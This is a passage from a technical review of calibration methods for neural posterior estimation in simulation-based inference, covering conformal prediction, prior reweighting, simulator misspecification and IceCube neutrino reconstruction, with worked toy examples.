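On a particle-physics problem with 1,024 simulations, a penalty strength λ of about 25 was enough to stop the overconfidence, but at about 1,000 and above the output collapsed to the prior. Delaunoy recommends 100 as a default.

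Balancing also made neural posterior estimation conservative on most of the five problems tested. The exception was "Two Moons", an artificial problem whose posterior is two crescents, where every method tested was overconfident with or without the balancing penalty. Flows were harder to balance than classifiers because a flow has to learn the prior from examples, while ratio estimation multiplies by the known prior. Starting the flow at the prior helped.

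Delaunoy does this with a fixed final map that turns a Gaussian into the prior. When the prior has sharp edges, the map also stops the flow from giving probability to impossible labels. A flow that puts a tenth of its probability past an edge has a log loss 0.11 nats higher than one with the same shape inside the edge and no probability outside it.

### Bayesian networks for small simulation budgets

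Some simulators are too slow to provide even a thousand examples. Balancing can fail with so few examples because its penalty has to be estimated from them. Delaunoy and colleagues used Bayesian neural networks instead.

The prior over weights is difficult to choose. A common choice is an independent Gaussian for each weight, but on one of the benchmarks the average prediction under such priors was miscalibrated before the network had seen any data, and a few simulations can't be expected to correct that. Delaunoy and colleagues therefore tuned the prior over weights so that the average prediction before training was close to the prior over labels, which is always calibrated. Training then moves the prediction from there only as far as the data justify.

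On four benchmarks, these networks were conservative or only slightly overconfident with as few as about ten simulations. However, they sometimes needed orders of magnitude more simulations than an ordinary network to assign the true values the same log-probability. Reducing the weight prior's influence a hundredfold narrowed this gap but brought back some overconfidence. Each prediction also required averaging the outputs of 100 networks.

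The method did better on a realistic cosmology problem, inferring the density of matter in the universe and how strongly it clumps from the positions of simulated galaxies. The full set of 44,100 simulations took more than 35 million processor hours, about 800 hours each. Delaunoy and colleagues trained on up to 1,800 of them and kept 200 for testing. With little training data, a single network could be overconfident, whereas the Bayesian network with the reduced weight prior was conservative and gave the true values a higher log-probability. With 200 test cases, the standard error at the 68% level is 3.3 percentage points, so the test could have missed a small shortfall in coverage.

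### A coverage term in the loss

Balancing affects coverage only indirectly. Falkiewicz and colleagues (2023) instead add a term to the loss that penalises either any difference between stated and actual coverage or only overconfidence. They use a differentiable version of coverage, because counting the labels inside a region gives no useful gradient when a slight change in the weights usually leaves the count the same.

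Delaunoy, a co-author, considers this a more desirable target than balance, but it takes more computation because training must estimate coverage on every batch. The term also can't remove the need for fresh data, because if it uses the same pairs as the log loss, a network that has memorised them could have good coverage on them and poor coverage elsewhere.

### Recalibrating the regions

Researchers can also leave the network alone and relabel its regions. They measure the coverage curve on held-out pairs and, for a desired coverage c, use the region at the level c′ for which

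coverage(c′) = c

Heyer and colleagues did this separately for each range of energy. Where the 68% regions contained only 63% of the true values, they reported the size of the 73% regions instead. Adding the shortfall to the level is a reasonable shortcut near 68%, but it fails at higher levels. If the predicted Gaussians are so narrow that the 68% regions have 51% coverage, the 90% regions have 75% coverage. Adding the missing 15 points would then give a level of 105%, which is impossible. Reading the level off the coverage curve gives the correct level, 98%.

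Recalibration takes little computation and can shrink regions as well as enlarge them. But it corrects only the regions, not the full probability map. It also targets average coverage, so it can leave particular types of event miscalibrated. If a single correction is fitted to two types of radio event with coverage shortfalls of 10 and 17 points, the regions will be too large for the first type and too small for the second.

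### Conformal prediction

With a finite number of held-out pairs, the measured coverage curve is itself uncertain. Conformal prediction allows for this. For each of N held-out pairs, compute a score sᵢ that is high when the label fits the prediction badly. To get regions with coverage c, let

k = (N + 1)c, rounded up to a whole number

and let t be the k-th smallest score. The region for a new input contains every label whose score is at most t.

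The guarantee follows from a ranking argument. If the new pair comes from the same distribution as the held-out pairs, its score is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places among all the scores, assuming no ties. The true label lies in the region exactly when its score is among the k lowest places, so

P( label in region ) = k / (N + 1) ≥ c

The probability exceeds c by less than 1/(N + 1). With 100 held-out pairs and c = 68%, k is 69 and the coverage is 69/101, or 68.3%. The proof doesn't depend on how good the network is. If N is too small, k can exceed N, and the region has to include every label. A 95% region needs at least 19 held-out pairs to avoid this.

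The probability in this proof averages over the held-out set as well as the new pair. For a particular held-out set of 100 pairs, the long-run coverage of the resulting 68% regions typically differs from the target by four or five percentage points. With 10,000 pairs, it differs by about half a point.

The guarantee doesn't hold for each input separately, because the ranking argument would then need held-out pairs with the same x, and their inputs vary. If a network in the toy problem always outputs the prior, conformal prediction leaves its 68% region at −1 to 1 for every reading. That region contains 84% of the labels when the reading is 0 and 50% when the reading is 2.

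#### The choice of score

Conformal prediction can make the regions worse even when the network's posterior is exact. Delaunoy describes a version by Patel and colleagues that uses 1/q(z|x) as the score, so the region contains every label whose predicted density is above one fixed threshold. The problem arises in the earlier mixture of clear events, with a posterior width of 0.5, and faint ones, with a width of 2, even if the network outputs the exact posterior for every event.

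| Score | Coverage for clear events | Coverage for faint events | Average coverage | Average length of region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/q(z\|x) | 92% | 44% | 68% | 2.04 |
| Smallest credible level that includes z | 68% | 68% | 68% | 2.49 |

A faint event's density is low everywhere, so few of its labels pass a threshold shared with clear events. The shared threshold does make the regions 18% shorter on average. Someone who wants to search as little sky as possible over many alerts might accept that tradeoff, but someone following up one faint event would be badly misled. Using the credible level as the score leaves the exact posterior's regions almost unchanged, and amounts to ordinary recalibration with a correction for the finite number of held-out pairs.

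### Too little data, the wrong family or poor optimisation

The failures have to come from too little data, too inflexible a family or unsuccessful optimisation, any of which can keep training from reaching the minimum of the log loss. They don't seem to come from reading the log loss as a distance to the posterior, because ratio estimation and approximate Bayesian computation, which don't minimise the log loss of the label, were overconfident too.

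A shortage of data is the best-supported cause of regions that are too small. It explains why overconfidence on the benchmarks mostly faded as the number of simulations increased, and IceCube's validation curves show the network overfitting exactly the showers whose regions were too small. Measuring coverage on the training pairs would help confirm this diagnosis in other networks. If the regions contain the training labels at the stated rate but miss new ones, the network needs more data or training should stop earlier. If coverage is already wrong on the training pairs, the cause is the family of distributions or the optimisation.

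Optimisation probably caused the coverage problem for IceCube's tracks, since the network had plenty of examples and barely overfitted. It may also explain why one sequential method in the 2022 study got no better at predicting the labels of the queue problem as the number of simulations grew.

There is little sign that the approximating family caused the coverage failures in any of these systems, which mostly used flexible flows. A family that is too simple also tends to produce a different pattern. When the single Gaussian was fitted to two peaks, the outer regions were wide enough but the inner ones were in the wrong place. Flows and classifiers both failed on Two Moons, so a limitation of the flow alone is unlikely to explain that failure. The radio detector's failure is harder to diagnose. Irregular electron showers may need more training examples than regular ones, or the part of the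 network that reads the signals may not extract enough information from them. Heyer and colleagues didn't test these explanations separately.

The right repair depends on the cause. For IceCube's high-energy showers, more simulations would address the cause, and an ensemble might reduce the problem in the meantime. Training one network takes one to two months on a single graphics processor, but the team has already trained about 20 shower models and could average their predictions. For tracks, an ensemble or balancing would probably enlarge the regions, which are already too large. Recalibrating by energy would shrink them, and a better learning-rate schedule might prevent the excess width from arising.

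## Data that differ from the training data

The coverage tests on neutrinos, radio signals and binary stars all drew their test cases from the same simulator as the training cases. Real data can differ from simulated data in two ways. The labels may follow another distribution, for example if real neutrinos tend to have higher energies than simulated ones. The inputs may look unlike anything the simulator produces, perhaps because the real ice contains dust that the simulated ice lacks. Either difference can make a well-calibrated network overconfident. A change in the distribution of labels can be corrected exactly, but errors in the simulator are much harder to fix.

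### The prior inside the network

A learned posterior contains the prior of the training set, including any selection effects, as with the radio network trained only on events that triggered its detector. *Neural Simulation-based Inference with Hierarchical Priors for Detached Eclipsing Binaries* deliberately builds a selection into its prior. It simulates only orbits tilted so that the two stars eclipse each other, and it favours pairs of nearly equal mass. If the measurements of a real pair constrain the masses only weakly, the network's estimate will shift towards equal masses.

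Suppose the network in the toy problem has learned the exact posterior for its training data, N(x/2, 1/2). It is then used on data whose labels follow N(2, 1) instead of N(0, 1). The instrument hasn't changed, so a reading is still the label plus noise with standard deviation 1. The correct posterior is now N((x + 2)/2, 1/2), and the network's centre is too low by 1, or 1.41 posterior standard deviations, for every reading.

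| Stated level | Coverage with labels from N(0, 1) | Coverage with labels from N(2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 21% |
| 68% | 68% | 33% |
| 90% | 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 95% | 71% |

The log loss rises from 1.07 to 2.07 nats. Ignoring the reading and always outputting N(2, 1) would give 1.42, so the network is now worse than a good prior. A single reading does not reveal the problem, because a reading of 3 is quite possible under either distribution.

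### Replacing the prior

If the likelihood p(x|z) is the same in both settings, dividing by the old prior and multiplying by the new one gives the new posterior:

p_new(z|x) ∝ p_old(z|x) · p_new(z) / p_old(z)

This is the continuous version of Richard and Lippmann's correction for class probabilities. In the toy problem the ratio of priors is

exp( −(z − 2)²/2 + z²/2 ) = exp(2z − 2)

The old posterior has the shape exp(−(z − x/2)²). Multiplying the two and completing the square gives

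exp( −(z − (x + 2)/2)² )

which is the exact new posterior, N((x + 2)/2, 1/2). For a reading of 3, the centre moves from 1.5 to 2.5.

With a normalizing flow, users can draw samples from the network and weight each one by the ratio. This works well only if the two priors overlap enough. In the toy problem, 10,000 weighted samples are equivalent to about 1,350 unweighted ones. If the new labels followed N(5, 1), a handful of samples would carry nearly all the weight. Weighting can't recover a label that never occurred in training.

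The network also has to be accurate for the new inputs. About 8% of the new readings exceed 4, compared with 0.2% of the training readings, so the network may fit readings above 4 poorly. Reweighting can't correct that.

Finally, users have to know the new prior. They can estimate it from many readings. The new readings have mean 2 and variance 2, so subtracting the noise variance of 1 gives a label distribution with mean 2 and variance 1. Users who have only a single alert have to assume a prior.

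If the selection of events depends only on the recorded signal x, it doesn't change the posterior for a kept event, because x already determines that the event passed. Users can therefore define both priors before selection or both after it. Dividing by the distribution of recorded events and multiplying by a distribution for all neutrinos would give too much weight to labels whose events the detector rarely records.

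### Learning the likelihood instead

Du, Krause and colleagues (2024) prefer to leave the prior out in *Unifying Simulation and Inference with Normalizing Flows*. They note that squared error has the same problem as the log loss, since its best output is the posterior mean, which depends on the training labels. They instead train a flow to output p(x|z), the distribution of inputs x for a given label z. The estimate is the label that makes the observed input most probable, and the 68% interval contains the labels for which −2 log p(x|z) is within 1 of its minimum.

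In the toy problem this gives the frequentist region from earlier, x ± 1, so a change in the distribution of labels doesn't affect its coverage. But the typical error is 1, compared with 0.71 for a posterior with the right prior.

Du and colleagues tested the method on simulated pions, short-lived particles that deposit their energy in the layers of a detector. They trained one set of networks on energies spread evenly between 1 and 100 GeV (giga-electronvolts) and another on energies spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, which gives many more low values. They compared the estimates at nine fixed energies. The biases of the two sets of flows were consistent with each other. The two sets of networks trained on squared error disagreed at many energies, and their bias was clearest near the ends of the range.

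The method has several drawbacks. The flow must model the whole input instead of a few labels, which Du and colleagues call "substantially more work". They avoided most of this work by reusing a flow built for fast simulation. Their inputs were also small, with only six numbers each, one energy per layer, whereas an IceCube event can involve light recorded by hundreds of sensors. Thiele adds that a network that compresses the input can't be trained jointly with a likelihood flow, and that getting a posterior from the likelihood requires MCMC sampling. Glüsenkamp warns that a search for the best label can get stuck at a wrong label.

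An estimate that doesn't depend on the prior can still be biased. Both sets of flows had an unexplained dip at 60 GeV. For a fast alert about one event, a learned posterior with reweighting therefore seems more practical. A learned likelihood makes more sense when users disagree about the prior, because they can combine it with any prior without retraining (Kelly, Frazier and colleagues, 2026, *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators*).

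### Varying the simulator during training

Both approaches assume that the simulator's likelihood is correct. If physicists know roughly how wrong one of its settings could be, they can vary that setting across training events, as in the earlier example of the amount of light a particle produces.

Suppose the real instrument in the toy problem may read too high or too low by a fixed offset b, and the best available knowledge of b is N(0, 1). If each training pair has a new offset drawn from this distribution, the readings have variance 3 and the network learns N(x/3, 2/3). The table compares this network's 68% regions with those of the original network.

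| Offset of the real instrument | Coverage, trained without offsets | Coverage, trained with varied offsets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 73% |
| 1 | 57% | 68% |
| 2 | 33% | 56% |
| Drawn from N(0, 1) for each case | 59% | 68% |

Varied training gives wider regions, which are conservative if the instrument is perfect and less overconfident if it isn't. But the 68% in the last row is an average over many possible instruments. A real observatory has one detector, so its events all share the same offset. Combining a thousand events as if their errors were independent gives a region that is far too small.

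Glüsenkamp tried this on the energy of simulated neutrinos, with the light yield (the amount of light that a given energy produces) as the uncertain setting. He trained separate networks with ranges of light yield up to 50% and tested them on events in which the light yield did not vary. As the range increased, the posteriors widened and the regions contained the true value more often. With ranges of 30% and 50%, the posteriors were also slightly non-Gaussian, and the coverage curves for base-ordered and highest-density regions began to differ.

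He expected this over-coverage, which also appears in the zero-offset row of the toy problem. The over-coverage confirms that the network took the uncertainty into account. A test on events with a light yield 30% too high would be more informative, because the method is meant to protect against such errors.

The binary-star study uses a similar technique. The radii and temperatures of its simulated stars can differ randomly by up to 5% from those that a standard model of stellar evolution predicts. According to the paper, another stellar model might shift many properties together, which this random variation wouldn't fully capture.

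### A goodness-of-fit test for each event

Varying the simulator protects only against errors that someone thought to include. Glüsenkamp therefore also wants to check whether each new input resembles the training data. His "extended supervised" method adds three parts to the usual label posterior q_φ(z|x):

- a posterior q(u|z, x) for latent variables u, which describe whatever the labels leave out
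- a generative model p_θ(x|z, u), which produces inputs from labels and latent variables
- a prior p(z, u)

The loss for one training pair is

−log q_φ(z|x) + log [ q(u|z̃, x) / ( p_θ(x|z̃, u) p(z̃, u) ) ]

where z̃ is a label drawn from the network's own posterior. The first term is the ordinary log loss, and the second is close to the (negative) evidence lower bound of a variational autoencoder. A training step works as follows:

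1. Compute the log loss for the true label z.
2. Draw z̃ from q_φ(z|x), then draw u from q(u|z̃, x).
3. Compute the second term, which is low if the generative model gives the input a high probability.
4. Update all the parts, but block the second term's gradients from reaching the label posterior.

Because of the last step, the extra parts don't affect the label posterior, and researchers can add them to a trained network.

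The test of a new input x_obs then takes four steps:

1. Draw z and u from the two posteriors for x_obs.
2. Use the generative model to produce an artificial input x_rep from them.
3. Compute T, the log-probability of an input given z and u, for both x_rep and x_obs. For neutrino events, T scales the photon counts by the number of sensors and the arrival times by the number of photons, so that bright and faint events are comparable.
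4. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of draws in which T(x_rep) exceeds T(x_obs).

A p-value near 1 means that the observed input is less probable than almost all the inputs the model would generate in its place. Unlike ordinary p-values, these need not be uniformly distributed when the model is correct, so Glüsenkamp compares them with the p-values of events like those in the training data.

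#### Showers and tracks

He trained the system on simulated showers that began inside a central region of a two-dimensional detector with 400 sensors. The labels were position and direction. He left out the energy, and the latent variable took over its role. He then rejected events with a p-value of 0.99 or more.

| Test events | p-values | Effect of the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Showers inside the region, as in training | fairly even | hardly any events lost |
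| Showers anywhere in the detector | similar, with an extra peak near 1 | removes most showers outside the region |
| Tracks 20 metres long | mostly near 1 | removes most tracks |

The tracks that passed had low energies and produced few photons. With so little light, a short track looks like a faint shower, and the model can't separate them. Glüsenkamp suggests a second cut on energy, or on the entropy of the posterior, which is high when an event contains little information.

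The toy problem has a worse example of a missed difference. With an exact generative model, a reading of 6 has a p-value of 0.986 and passes the cut, although a reading that far from zero occurs only about once in 45,000 training cases. It passes because the posterior moves towards the unusual reading, to a label of about 3, and a reading of 6 is less surprising given that label. When the labels follow N(2, 1), only about 0.1% of readings fail, even though the 68% regions contain the truth only 33% of the time. A histogram of a few hundred readings would reveal the change, since the readings would average 2 instead of 0.

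The test also relies on a learned copy of the simulator, and a poor copy makes the test less sensitive. Thiele describes the more common version, which draws labels from the posterior and runs the real simulator on them. This version takes more computation, and a failure could mean either a poorly trained network or a wrong simulator. But it can detect errors in the simulator, which coverage tests can't.

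### IceCube's network on real events

The true directions of real neutrinos are unknown, so nobody can measure coverage on them directly. Abbasi and colleagues instead compared the best-fit directions of real events with those of simulated ones, using three months of data for showers and two and a half months for tracks. They first scaled the simulation to the observed number of events, so they compared only the shapes of the distributions.

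The agreement was about as good as with conventional methods. The showers had a few outliers, which the team attributes to too few simulated background events and to properties of the ice missing from the simulation. The shower network was trained only on electron neutrinos, but it reconstructed most of the downward-going muons in the sample as downward-going.

Matching histograms are fairly weak evidence about the error regions, because a network with the same best-fit directions but regions half as wide would produce identical histograms.

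The team also altered the simulated test events by changing how the ice absorbs and scatters light, removing the brightest sensors, and shifting the sensors' positions and clocks. Ice properties mattered slightly more for showers, and sensor positions mattered more for tracks, whose directions are about ten times as precise. These checks measured the accuracy of the best-fit direction but not the coverage of the regions. The team didn't vary the ice when training the published network and leaves that for future work.

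### Correcting for a wrong simulator

When the model is wrong, conventional Bayesian methods err in a fairly predictable way. As data accumulate, they settle on the parameters whose predictions have the smallest KL divergence from the truth, according to *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026). A neural posterior has no such guarantee. Kelly and colleagues explain that if no setting of the simulator reproduces the observed data, the network has to extrapolate, which often makes it overconfident or misleading. *MA-SBI* (2026) warns that even small errors in a simulator can cause the posterior to collapse.

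For example, a simulator might produce 100 readings with noise of standard deviation 1, and a network might take their mean and variance as input. The simulated variances are nearly always between 0.6 and 1.5. If the real noise has standard deviation 2, the observed variance is about 4, and the network's output is essentially arbitrary.

Robust neural posterior estimation, which Ward and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds a model of the error to each summary of the data:

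1. Assume that each observed summary equals a simulated one plus an error. The error is usually tiny but occasionally large.
2. Learn which combinations of summaries the simulator tends to produce.
3. Sample "denoised" summaries that are plausible for the simulator and consistent with the observed ones.
4. Feed these to the network and pool the resulting posteriors.

The method also estimates the probability that each summary has a large error, which shows researchers where the simulator fails. In the example, it would flag the variance, replace it with a value near 1, and infer the label from the mean. This would remove the extrapolation and give a sensible centre, but the network's regions would still be based on noise of width 1. They would therefore remain miscalibrated, at about half the width they should be.

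Kelly and colleagues combine this method with training that concentrates on simulations close to the observed data. With a broad prior, most simulations can be wasted. In one model of a brain cell, 99.98% of simulations had undefined features. On two artificial problems and one real one, the combination was more accurate and better calibrated than standard methods, and it fit the data better. It works on one dataset at a time, so it would suit a single careful analysis better than a stream of alerts.

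Other methods use extra information. RoPE needs real examples with known labels, while MA-SBI corrects the posterior with side information about the data, such as text. On one benchmark, MA-SBI's corrected posterior was statistically equivalent to an ideal posterior. RoPE did better than MA-SBI on an epidemic model with delayed weekend reports, because the labelled examples were enough to fully determine the distortion.

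A better fit to the data doesn't guarantee better parameter estimates, because a wrong simulator can sometimes match the data with the wrong parameters. *Neural Estimation of Summary Statistics for Simulation-Based Inference with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2026) used real radio measurements and a simulator known to be wrong. Refining the network's posterior with a slower sampling method markedly improved its predictions of the measured signal. But *Scalable Diffusion SBI for Compositional Inference under Simulator Misspecification* (2026) notes a lack of methods that turn better predictions into better posteriors.

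### Image classifiers in new settings

For classifiers, researchers often study covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but p(z|x) does not. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), for example, tests calibration methods on photographs and sketches of the same kinds of object. An exact posterior would stay calibrated under covariate shift because it is correct for every input, but a network that is calibrated only on average can lose calibration. In the earlier example of clear and faint events with a single error width, raising the share of faint events from 50% to 80% would lower overall coverage from 68% to 51%.

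Temperature scaling has the same weakness. If the accuracy of the earlier two-class network falls from 90% to 75% on images from a new source and its scores stay the same, the right temperature rises from 2.3 to 4.6.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks in which the test images differed realistically from the training images, such as mammograms from different scanners, tissue slides with different stains, and drawings in place of photographs (*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, 2025). Models fine-tuned from large pretrained networks were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted images. Recent methods designed for shifted data didn't necessarily do much better than simpler corrections.

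For single networks, the most effective step was to add a few unrelated images, such as pictures of textures, to the held-out set used to fit the correction. Roschewitz and colleagues also found that improving calibration on shifted images often made it worse on familiar ones. This is probably because the unrelated images lower the network's confidence on all images, which helps only where confidence was too high.

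Ensembles improved calibration on both kinds of image, and fine-tuned ensembles did best overall. Correcting each member before averaging worked better on shifted images than correcting the average. Members' predictions probably differ more on unfamiliar images, so averaging lowers confidence most where it should be low. A single correction fitted to the average on familiar images could partly undo this. Adding unrelated images gave ensembles a worse trade-off between familiar and shifted data.
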